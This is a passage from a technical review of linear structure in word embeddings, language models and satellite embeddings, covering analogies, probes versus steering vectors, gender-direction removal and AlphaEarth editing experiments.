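Third, logarithms give better analogies than raw ratios. Raw ratios contain patterns from products of attributes, and if attributes differ widely in strength, the product of two strong ones can outrank a single weak one. An embedding then includes some products before it includes all the attributes. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed the advantage of logarithms on Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

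Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported in 2020 that an analogy still holds even when the training text contains no co-occurrences of the pairs that illustrate it, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". A model with eight binary attributes has 256 words, so its co-occurrence table has 65,536 entries. Deleting the pairs that differ only in gender changes one entry in each row, or 0.4% of the total, so the main patterns are almost unaffected. When Korchinski and colleagues made such deletions in the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell very little.

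The gender direction therefore comes from how male and female words co-occur with the rest of the vocabulary, not from sentences that contrast kings with queens. This also makes it robust. In a model with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the words and added noise, and accuracy remained excellent as long as the embedding had at least 12 dimensions. When the co-occurrence table is noisy, however, too many dimensions reduce accuracy because the extra ones encode the noise.

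### Error terms for a failed analogy

The attribute model satisfies a condition that earlier theories had taken as their starting point. For every neighbouring word *c*,

*p*(*c* | king) / *p*(*c* | queen) ≈ *p*(*c* | man) / *p*(*c* | woman).

As Korchinski and colleagues recount, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst derived the parallelogram from this condition in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2019). The derivation requires the ratios to be exactly equal and the embedding to keep the whole PMI table, so it does not cover ratios that are only approximately equal or embeddings too small to keep the whole table.

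*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) objected to a preprint of that work for treating four points as a parallelogram if opposite sides were equally long. In three or more dimensions, such a figure may not be flat, so its opposite sides may not be parallel.

Their own account gives the exact gap between "queen" and king − man + woman. In the PMI table, the entry of this gap for a neighbouring word *c* is

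ρ(*c*) + [σ(*c*; woman, king) − σ(*c*; queen, man)] − [τ(woman, king) − τ(queen, man)].

The first term is a paraphrase error,

ρ(*c*) = log [*p*(*c* | queen, man) / *p*(*c* | woman, king)].

It is zero if *c* is as likely to appear near "queen" and "man" together as near "woman" and "king" together. The other terms measure dependence within each pair. τ(woman, king) is the PMI of those two words, and σ is their PMI calculated only from places where *c* is nearby. These terms cancel if "woman" and "king" are about as strongly associated as "queen" and "man".

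An analogy can therefore fail because the four words don't have matching meanings, or because the words in one pair occur together unusually often or rarely in the text. Allen and Hospedales computed the errors on a sample of Wikipedia and found that their sum was smallest for "queen", the correct answer. The arithmetic can also work by accident for words that don't form a true analogy, because a compressed embedding discards most directions of the PMI table and the errors may lie in those directions.

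The equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones, so it cannot predict that the errors will be small. The attribute model predicts small errors, but only by assuming independence. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, Allen (2022) later sorted relations into types and derived a different geometry for each, so we shouldn't expect every relation to take the form of a single offset.

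### What next-word prediction rewards

The linear structure in language models needs a separate explanation, because these models don't compress a table of word pairs. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model in which a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, and the next word, "king" or "queen", determines both.

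By the earlier formula for next-word probabilities, the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king" is the dot product of the text's final embedding and the offset between the two words' vectors:

λ(*x*) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If these odds are the same in every text that leaves gender open, and the odds of "woman" against "man" have the same value in those texts, then the two offsets have equal dot products with the embeddings of all such texts. Any difference between the offsets must therefore be orthogonal to all of those embeddings. This is the logarithm argument applied to texts instead of neighbouring words.

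The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent. In real text, though, the odds of a female word are different in a passage about nurses than in one about generals. Jiang and colleagues consider the condition too strict for language and give a second argument that doesn't need it.

Some texts determine the gender of the next word. After "Her Majesty the", the odds of "king" against "queen" should be close to zero, which the formula gives only if the dot product is very large. Training therefore keeps pushing the offset from "king" to "queen" to have a larger dot product with texts that require a female word and a more negative one with texts that require a male word.

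This amounts to fitting a linear classifier. On such problems, gradient descent, the standard method of training by many small corrections, tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which separates the two groups by the widest gap. That direction depends on the embeddings of the texts, not on the pair of words. The offset from "man" to "woman" must separate the same texts, so it moves towards the same direction, and the cosine between the two offsets approaches 1.

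Jiang and colleagues proved this for a small part of the training problem, with two fixed text embeddings, one for each value of the concept. A second theorem covers the case where the text embeddings also change, provided all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them, the average cosine between offsets for the same concept was at least 0.97.

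In Llama 2, offsets for the same concept were noticeably aligned and offsets for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, but the alignment was weaker than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker alignment to the complexity of language and suggest that some concepts may need more than one dimension.

### How parallelism changes during training

A proof about endless training doesn't establish how parallel the offsets are when training stops. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved mathematically for how a linear network, which only multiplies its input by matrices, changes throughout training. Using data made up of red and blue squares and circles, they tracked the cosine between the circle-to-square offset for red items and the same offset for blue items.

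At any moment, this cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone. It is the formula from the example of kings and queens, with ν = *h*²/*g*². The inputs and the training targets have their own values of ν, and after endless training of a network with one hidden layer, the cosine is

(1 − √(ν_input ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input ν_target)).

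Suppose ν is 1 for the inputs, so their shape offsets are perpendicular, and 0.25 for the targets, whose offsets have a cosine of 0.6. The network ends with a ν of 0.33, which gives a cosine of about 0.5. Extra layers bring the cosine closer to that of the targets, and with six hidden layers it would be 0.53. The network's offsets would be perfectly parallel if either the inputs or the targets had no interaction.

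If training starts from very small weights and interactions in the data are weak enough, the cosine between offsets rises almost to 1, stays there for a long time, and then declines if training continues. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore differ in how parallel their offsets are because they started from different weights or stopped training at different times.

Practical networks also apply nonlinear functions between their matrix multiplications. Yang and colleagues proved that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinear function never make the offsets more parallel and usually make them less so. They tested this on DINOv3, an image model, and Gemma 4, a language model, by removing the nonlinear function just before the activations they measured. In DINOv3, shape offsets became more parallel or stayed the same at every layer. In Gemma 4, offsets between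 languages, such as from "man" to "hombre", became more parallel for all 18 sets of word pairs, but linear probes gained only about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

The exact solutions rely on strong assumptions, such as that there are only two concepts, the data is symmetrical and the final layer is always at its optimum. Small image networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes followed the main predictions about depth and starting weights. The theory is most useful for explaining why a cosine well below 1 is a normal result of training and not necessarily a sign that it is incomplete.

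### What generalisation requires

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assume that a model already handles unseen combinations of properties and ask what its embeddings must then look like. They keep the embeddings fixed and train linear readouts on some combinations to recognise each property in all combinations. The readouts must meet three conditions.

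- Divisibility: for every combination of properties, some point in the space gets that combination from the readouts.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The theorem concerns *k* yes-or-no properties and readouts trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. In one version, the permitted sets are all sets of 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. In the other, each permitted set contains any starting combination plus the *k* combinations that differ from it in one property. For example, if the properties are wetness, place and time of day, a set of the second kind could be a dry street by day, a wet street by day, a dry field by day and a dry street at night. Readouts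 trained on these four must also recognise a wet field at night.

If all three conditions hold, the embeddings satisfy additive composition exactly, and the offsets of different properties are perpendicular. The proof again uses the maximum-margin direction. Stability forces every training example to lie equally close to the boundary, so changing the time of day cannot alter the readout for wetness. The weights of that readout must therefore be parallel to the wetness offset and perpendicular to all the others. In this ideal case, the direction used to read a property is also the direction to add to change it, and adding it does not affect the other readouts. Conversely, additive embeddings with perpendicular offsets are sufficient for this kind of generalisation.

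Real image models have part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested versions of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone, on three image collections that systematically combine properties such as shape, size, colour and position. For each value of a property, they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value, then measured how well sums of these averages reproduced the individual embeddings.

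The sums explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine was about 0.54 between offsets for the same property and about 0.1 between offsets for different properties, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models with more additive embeddings were also better at recognising unseen combinations. These percentages apply only to the part of the embedding that linear probes for the properties use, after rescaling to stop a few directions from dominating. They don't measure how additive the rest is, and an edit vector may change that part too.

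The theorem relies heavily on the stability condition, which isn't realistic in its exact form. Two probes trained on different samples of images practically never give identical probabilities for every input. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. Without it, they construct embeddings from which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly, although sums explain as little as 32% of the variance. The theorem doesn't establish that approximate stability requires approximate additivity, though this seems reasonable. The correlation with accuracy is weaker support, since a better model might improve in both respects for some other reason.

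Requiring linear readouts to work for every combination of properties is also a strong assumption. Uselis and colleagues prove that linear readouts for *k* properties need at least *k* dimensions if all combinations can occur. A network that relies on superposition has more features than dimensions, so its linear readouts must be imperfect for some combinations, presumably ones it rarely encounters.

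### Frequent and rare facts

If linear structure comes from training data, it should be weaker where the data are thin. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this on factual relations such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. They used linear relational embeddings, which approximate a language model's route from subject to answer by

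*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

Here *s* is the middle-layer activation for the subject, such as "Miles Davis", and *o* is the final activation from which the model produces "trumpet". The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject of a relation. A constant offset is the special case in which *W* leaves *s* unchanged, so this kind of linearity is less strict than parallel offsets.

Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples of each relation, using the model's response to small changes in *s*. They then used these estimates to edit the activation for a subject, for example to make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that worked correlated more strongly with how often a relation's subjects and answers appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with how often the subjects appeared overall (0.66).

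On average, more than 90% of edits worked once subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues had snapshots of the OLMo models from throughout training, and in those models how early a relation reached the threshold made little difference. Some relations below the threshold were also linear.

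A model can recall a fact without this linear structure, as it does for the relation between a star and its constellation. The stars and constellations in the test appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked. A different linear map might have done better than the one estimated from eight examples, and frequent relations may differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency.

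Word analogies survive even when sentences containing both words of a pair are removed from the training text, which seems to conflict with the importance of co-occurrence. This may be because gender affects the neighbours of thousands of words, so sentences with both "king" and "queen" add little. But the link between the star Arcturus and the constellation Boötes is specific to those two names, and a model has few ways to learn it except from text that mentions both.

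## Reading a property and changing it take different vectors

A linear probe can read a property perfectly and still give a bad vector for changing it. Its weights only need to score existing embeddings correctly. If the embeddings mix the property with another one, the weights must cancel out the other property to give the right score. Adding those weights to an embedding then changes both properties.

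### One embedding and four candidate vectors

Suppose a model represents each photograph of a street by the two numbers (*a* + *b*, *b*), where *a* is how wet the street is and *b* is how dark the sky is. Both *a* and *b* have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because wet streets usually come with dark skies.

Making the street wetter by 1 without changing the sky adds 1 to the first number and 0 to the second, so the clean edit vector is (1, 0). Matched pairs would give this vector, since two photographs with equally dark skies differ only in the first number.

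To read *a*, you subtract the second number from the first, so the probe's weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to an embedding raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1. This raises *a*, their difference, by 2 and lowers *b*, the second number, by 1, so the street gets wetter and the sky gets brighter.

The difference of means compares wet streets with dry ones. For every 1 the two groups differ in *a*, they differ by 0.8 in *b* on average, so the difference points along (1.8, 0.8). Adding this vector raises *a* by 1 and *b* by 0.8.

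Another option, which requires no labels, is the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. Here it is roughly (1, 0.51), and it changes the sky slightly more than the street.

| Source of the vector | Vector added | Change in *a* | Change in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Probe weights | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| Difference of means | (1.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 |
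| First principal component | (1, 0.51) | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Balancing the examples so that *a* and *b* are uncorrelated would correct the difference of means to exactly (1, 0), but the probe's weights would still be (1, −1). Calculating the principal component from the offsets of matched pairs, instead of from the embeddings themselves, also improves it, although someone still has to decide which direction along it is "wetter".

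Multiplying the weights of the best linear probe by the covariance matrix of the embeddings gives the direction of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) take this result from brain imaging in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the street example, the variances are 3.6 and 1 and the covariance is 1.8, so the probe's weights (1, −1) become (3.6 − 1.8, 1.8 − 1) = (1.8, 0.8). The same arithmetic applies to probes on word vectors, satellite embeddings or the activations of a language model.

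### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors to explain image classifiers. To get one for stripes, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, records the network's activations for both at one layer, and trains a linear probe to separate them. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the probe's boundary, so it consists of the probe's weights.

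Kim and colleagues used these vectors to measure whether a concept such as stripes matters to a class such as "zebra". For each zebra picture, they calculated how fast the network's "zebra" score changes as one adds a tiny amount of the stripes vector to the activation. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra pictures for which the "zebra" score goes up. Any set of pictures will produce some vector, so they repeated the training with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose TCAV scores didn't differ significantly from 0.5.

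This method makes a tiny edit, using the probe weights as the edit vector. Suppose the score for some class in the street example equals *b* and doesn't depend on *a*. Adding a little of (1, −1) lowers the score for every picture, so wetness gets a TCAV score of 0 and seems to reduce the class score. This mistake would pass the significance test, because retraining the classifier would give about the same weights each time. The difference of means gives a TCAV score of 1, so wetness seems to raise the class score. Of the three vectors, only (1, 0) correctly leaves the class score unchanged.

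Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two kinds of vector on images for which they knew the correct direction. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped the parts of computer-generated birds. The offset between the versions of each image with and without the change gave the correct direction. In every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, the difference of means aligned better with these offsets than the classifier weights did. The classifier weights separated the images better. Natural concepts that tend to occur together would be a harder test for the difference of means than most of these artificial changes.

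Both methods have trouble with concepts that the network has always seen together. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on synthetic pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. The concept vectors for "red" and "triangle" then pointed partly the same way. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, even though the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so probably wasn't relying on colour. The vectors for different colours often had negative cosines with each other, so adding "red" also subtracts some "blue" and "green".

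Nicolson and colleagues also found contradictions between layers. In one network, the concept "cross" seemed to count in favour of a class at one layer and against it at another, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer. They proved that two vectors at different layers have exactly the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats each time one adds the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. They still consider concept vectors useful, but recommend testing several layers and checking how the vectors for related concepts align.

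### Probes and offsets in different coordinates

Yao, Li and Liu give a more general reason why probe weights are not edit vectors. Suppose we multiply the first number in the street example by ten, making the embedding (10(*a* + *b*), *b*), and undo this in the next layer's weights so that the network behaves as before. The clean edit vector becomes (10, 0), but the probe's weights become (0.1, −1), because the first number must now be divided by ten to give the same score.

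Adding the new edit vector has the same effect as adding the old one, but adding the new probe weights raises *a* by about 1 instead of 2, while still lowering *b* by 1. The cosine between the probe and the edit vector drops from 0.71 to 0.10. So the effect of adding probe weights depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

In general, if a change of coordinates multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix *A*, then an offset *v* and probe weights *w* become

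*v*′ = *Av* and *w*′ = (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*.

Under a linear change of coordinates, a probe *w* changes in a way that keeps the score *w* · *h* the same. Yao and colleagues proved that in two or more dimensions, no nonzero rule for converting probes into offsets works consistently under every such change. The problem is easy to miss because computers store both probes and offsets as lists of *d* numbers.

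Converting a probe into a vector requires an inner product, which is a way of measuring lengths and angles. Suppose the inner product of *u* and *v* is *u* · *Kv* for a suitable matrix *K*. The probe *w* then corresponds to the vector *K*⁻¹*w*, because the inner product of that vector with any embedding *h* is *w* · *h*. If *K* is the identity matrix, the inner product is the ordinary dot product and the vector is the probe weights, (1, −1). If *K* is the inverse of the covariance matrix, the vector is the difference of means, (1.8, 0.8). If *K* makes the offsets for *a* and *b* perpendicular with length 1, the vector is (1, 0). Adding raw probe weights therefore means choosing the dot product without giving a reason for it.

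Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, keep the two kinds of vector separate. Each feature has encoder weights, which detect it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the sum. Under a change of coordinates, the encoder weights transform like a probe and the decoder vector transforms like an offset, so the decoder vector is the natural choice for editing. But it will only change the intended property if the autoencoder has learned a feature for that property alone.

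The difference also matters when moving a vector from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of three language models. They transferred edit vectors with the map from the first model to the second, but probes required the transpose of the map from the second to the first, because the second model's activations must be mapped back before the first model's probe can score them. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the second model's own probes. Transferred edit vectors computed as differences of means had 44 to 93% of the effect of the second model's own, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons.

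### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product according to what the vectors mean. They start from properties that can vary independently, such as gender and language, where "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call such properties causally separable, and they call an inner product causal if it makes the offsets of any two such properties perpendicular.

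At the last layer of a language model, the dot product of the offset γ(queen) − γ(king) and the text embedding λ(*x*) gives the log-odds of "queen" against "king". The offset is therefore a probe for how strongly the text makes a female word likely. But it isn't necessarily the right vector to add to λ(*x*), since adding it could also change the odds of a French word.

According to Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues require that adding any positive amount of an edit vector makes the property more likely and leaves the probability of every causally separable property unchanged. They find such a vector by multiplying the word offset by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors in the vocabulary.

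The street example shows why this can work. Suppose the word offsets for two properties are (1, −1) and (0, 1), the same vectors as the probes for *a* and *b*. If words vary independently and equally along these offsets, the covariance matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying (1, −1) by this inverse gives (1, 0), the clean edit vector.

The method depends on the two properties being uncorrelated across the vocabulary. If their correlation were 0.8, the same calculation would give a vector that lowers *b* by 0.8 for every unit it raises *a*. Park and colleagues assume independence for causally separable properties, but even when two properties can be combined freely, the vocabulary may not contain all the combinations equally often.

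Where the assumption holds, the causal inner product unifies the three senses of "linear" that Park and colleagues distinguished. The direction shared by the word offsets is also a probe for text embeddings, and the inner product converts it into an edit vector. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent procedure, called whitening, that transforms the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and then uses the ordinary dot product.

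Park and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 with properties such as gender, plurality and translation between languages. Offsets for most causally separable properties were close to perpendicular under the causal inner product. When they added the gender vector to the embeddings of texts where "king" was the expected next word, the odds of "queen" rose, while the odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed. Not every relation had a common direction, and Lee and colleagues list the relation between a thing and its parts as an exception.

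The theory applies only to the last layer, because the formula for the odds holds only there. At earlier layers, more nonlinear computation lies between the activation and the choice of word. Lee and colleagues point out that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. One study they cite found that both worked best at layer 15 of 28. The method also needs pairs of words that differ in the property. Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that truthfulness has no such pairs.

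### When random vectors look perpendicular too

The last layer of Llama 2 has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. So we would expect a cosine near zero if the directions had nothing to do with meaning.

Golechha and Nandi (2024) raised this objection in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, in response to a later paper by Park and co-authors that applied the causal inner product to nested categories, such as mammals within animals. They found the same perpendicular structure almost everywhere they looked, including where the theory gave no reason to expect it. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the objection to the original paper in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Whitening adds to the problem because it evens out the few directions in which word vectors vary most, which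 would otherwise give unrelated vectors something in common.

The objection undermines perpendicular offsets as evidence that a model has learned which properties are independent. It weakens the evidence that offsets for the same property share a direction much less, since random offsets wouldn't share one. For someone editing an embedding, it also matters little if unrelated properties stay fixed for a trivial reason. The hard cases are properties that usually occur together, such as wet streets and dark skies, and near-zero cosines between unrelated properties don't test those cases.

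### Removing the gender direction

Researchers have also tried to delete a property by removing its direction. Bolukbasi and co-authors did this for gender in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They took the offsets of ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and found that one principal component accounted for most of their variation. If *g* is this direction with length 1, one can remove it from a word vector *h* by calculating

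*h* − (*h* · *g*)*g*.

They did this for words that should be neutral, such as occupations, and rescaled the resulting vectors. The share of generated analogies that raters judged to be stereotyped fell from 19% with the original vectors to 6% with the edited ones.

Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that much of the bias remained after the removal. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", then clustered their edited vectors into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words. The boundary between two such clusters is flat, so a linear rule could still recover the original leaning of most of these words. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" no longer leaned towards "she", but they were still close to each other.

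The street example has the same problem. Removing the clean edit vector (1, 0) from every embedding leaves only *b*, which still has a correlation of 0.8 with *a*. If both are normally distributed, you could use *b* to guess whether *a* is above average and be right about 80% of the time. Removing the difference of means, (1.8, 0.8), leaves a multiple of 0.8*a* − *b*, which is uncorrelated with *a*. So the vector that changes a property most cleanly can be the wrong one to remove to hide it.

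Bolukbasi and co-authors calculated their gender direction from ten pairs of words that are male or female by definition. The bias they wanted to remove also included everything that tends to accompany gender in text, and that one direction didn't capture all of it.

### Which vectors steer language models

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and co-authors (2025), tests the same vectors on detection and steering. For detection, a vector has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, and the score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. For steering, the researchers add the vector to the activations of a Gemma 2 model while it answers a request. A second language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the request and reading fluently. AxBench combines the ratings so that a low score on any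 of them pulls down the total. These are the averages over two layers in each of two models.

| Source of the vector | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Probe weights | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| First principal component | 0.65 | 0.11 |

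Probe weights detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but their steering score was less than half as high. Choosing autoencoder features for their accuracy on labelled texts greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. These features' low scores are surprising because Wu and co-authors took the concepts from descriptions of the features. Asking the model to include the concept scored 0.89, far higher than any of the five methods.

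A vector can look better at steering merely because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by comparing vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the difference of means,

(Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a number. When λ is close to zero, the formula gives the best linear probe, provided that there are enough examples to estimate Σ. As λ grows, the result turns towards the difference of means.

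In versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the best probes ranked a text with the property above one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. For both truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with vectors closer to the difference of means. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the pattern held in 59 of 60 cases. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of means.

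For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a vector between the two steered 27 to 56% better. The street example shows how an intermediate vector can steer better. As λ increases, the direction turns from (1, −1) to (1.8, 0.8), and at λ = 0.45 it matches the clean vector, (1, 0). In two dimensions it has to pass through the clean vector, but in thousands of dimensions it will generally miss it. Most of the advantage for sentiment seems to have arisen because the probe had learned from complete reviews, whereas the steering test used prompts. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the two kinds of text matched.

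Sometimes researchers find no vector that reliably changes the property. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to make a model answer more questions correctly by adding a vector for correctness. It tested seven ways of choosing the vector, including probe weights, the difference of means and three trained adapters. The model's answers changed, but no method consistently helped it get more new questions right. One adapter had earned higher rewards during training but did no better than a random vector on 12 new tasks. The tests were too small to rule out a modest improvement. Still, a probe could plausibly detect which answers are likely to be right even if no vector can supply the knowledge the model lacks.

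### Representations that form but go unused

Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often make together. The first, about representation formation (the step from the input to the embedding), is that a linear rule can recover the property from the embedding with an acceptably small error. The second, about representation use (the step from the embedding to the output), is that changing the property in the embedding produces the corresponding change in the output. Probes test the first claim, but testing the second requires an intervention.

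*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found cases where information could be read from a model's activations but steering did not change it. A nonlinear classifier recovered five kinds of factual information from activations at a middle layer of Gemma 2 with more than 70% accuracy. Applying the model's own output step directly to those activations recovered none of the five, and steering with the difference of means had no effect. Across 24 kinds of concept, steering worked better where the output step could recover the concept. Because only a nonlinear classifier recovered the facts at the middle layer, they may not meet Lee and colleagues' definition of formation, which requires a linear rule.

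An edit can fail because the vector is wrong, even if the model's output depends on the property. A successful edit can also mislead. Suppose that a network's output depends on the darkness of the sky but not on the wetness of the street, and that its embedding is (*a* + *b*, *b*), where *a* is wetness and *b* is darkness. A probe can read wetness perfectly from this embedding. Adding the difference of means for wetness changes the output because the vector also darkens the sky, so a researcher could easily conclude that the network uses wetness. Adding (1, 0), which changes only wetness, leaves the output unchanged.

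## Shifting one property: the satellite-embedding experiments

A word analogy has one right answer, so it can't measure how much an edit changed a property or what else it changed. Satellite embeddings allow a finer test because each one represents a real place with a known rainfall, temperature and elevation. In experiments on places across the United States, adding a vector hardly changed the intended property, although a linear probe could predict that property very accurately from the embeddings. The experiments don't rule out some simpler explanations, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that no single offset works everywhere.

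### Scoring a targeted shift

A targeted shift tries to change one property of one item. It starts from the embedding *e*(*x*) and takes a step in a direction *u* of length 1:

*h* = *e*(*x*) + *n*σ*u*

Here σ is the standard deviation of a reference group of embeddings along *u*, and *n* sets the step size. A search then returns the item *y* whose embedding is nearest to *h*, and the researcher compares the properties of *y* with those of *x*.

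The target effect is the change in the intended property *p*, divided by that property's standard deviation:

(*p*(*y*) − *p*(*x*)) / *s*_p.

The collateral change is the average of |*q*(*y*) − *q*(*x*)| / *s*_q over all the other properties *q*. Dividing by the standard deviation *s*_q puts properties measured in millimetres and in degrees on one scale, and the absolute value stops a rise in one property from cancelling a fall in another.

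Suppose the standard deviation is 400 mm for rainfall and 5 °C for temperature, and a shift leads from a place with 300 mm of rain to one with 420 mm that is 2 °C cooler and has equally dense vegetation. The target effect is 120/400, or 0.3. The collateral change is the average of 0.4 for temperature and 0 for vegetation, which is 0.2.

These scores need baselines. One is a step in a random direction, which should raise the target about as often as it lowers it, so its average effect on the target should be near zero. Its average collateral change won't be near zero, because moving to any other place changes something. Another baseline uses no arithmetic and is simply the nearest real place that already has the desired change. This indicates roughly how much else usually differs between two such places.

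### The embeddings and the places

The embeddings come from AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that uses 64 numbers to summarise a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) trained the model to reproduce many kinds of measurement from those numbers, including rainfall, air temperature and elevation, so probes should be able to read these properties.

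Google describes the published embeddings as "designed to be linearly composable", meaning that users can average them or transform them with vector arithmetic and keep their meaning. For a fixed offset, this can't be exactly true. All AlphaEarth embeddings have length 1, and if *e* and *e* + *v* both have length 1, then

*e* · *v* = −‖*v*‖²/2.

Only places with this dot product can be edited exactly by *v*, but a search can tolerate some error. When all the stored embeddings have length 1, the one nearest to *h* has the largest dot product with *h*, whatever the length of *h*.

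Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, collected embeddings for a grid of points about 2.75 km apart across the contiguous United States. The dataset has about 1.73 million embeddings for each year from 2017 to 2023, or 12.1 million in total, each paired with 26 environmental variables covering climate, vegetation, soil, water, terrain and human settlement.

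### Shift, transplant and analogy

Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, used this collection to test three kinds of edit.

The simplest was the targeted shift, which they tried at 500 starting places for six properties: rainfall, temperature, greenness, elevation, soil organic carbon and evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants release into the air). For each starting place, they took the 100 nearest neighbours, which span about 25 to 50 km on the ground, and calculated the principal components of their embeddings. They chose whichever of the ten leading components correlated most strongly with the target property, moved 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 standard deviations along it, and retrieved the nearest stored embedding.

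They compared this local direction with a global one, which they chose in the same way from 50,000 places across the country. They also used the random-direction and real-place baselines.

The transplant test tried to give one place a property of another, for example giving a forested mountain *A* the rainfall of a wet lowland *B* while keeping *A*'s terrain and vegetation. Rahman and colleagues found the local components at *A* that correlated most with rainfall and replaced *A*'s values on them with *B*'s. This amounts to adding to *e*(*A*) the part of the offset *e*(*B*) − *e*(*A*) that lies along those components. It can work only if those components encode nothing but rainfall. On a mountainside, where rainfall changes with altitude, a component that tracks rainfall will probably track elevation too.

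The analogy test used places *A* and *B* that differed mainly in one property, such as a dry place and a wet one with similar terrain. The aim was to find a place like a third place, *C*, but as wet as *B*. One version added the whole offset, *B* − *A*, to *C*, and another added only the part along directions in which *C*'s neighbours vary.

The paper's formula for the analogy test is *A* − *B* + *C*, but its description of the method adds *B* − *A* to *C*. If *A* is dry and *B* is wet, only *B* − *A* makes *C* wetter. With *A* − *B*, the test would fail even if every offset were perfectly parallel, so the analogy result is hard to interpret without checking the code.

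All three tests went badly. In the targeted shifts, global directions barely beat random ones. Local directions did somewhat better but also changed other properties substantially. Rahman and colleagues describe the other two results only in words, saying that the edited embeddings didn't match the expected properties.

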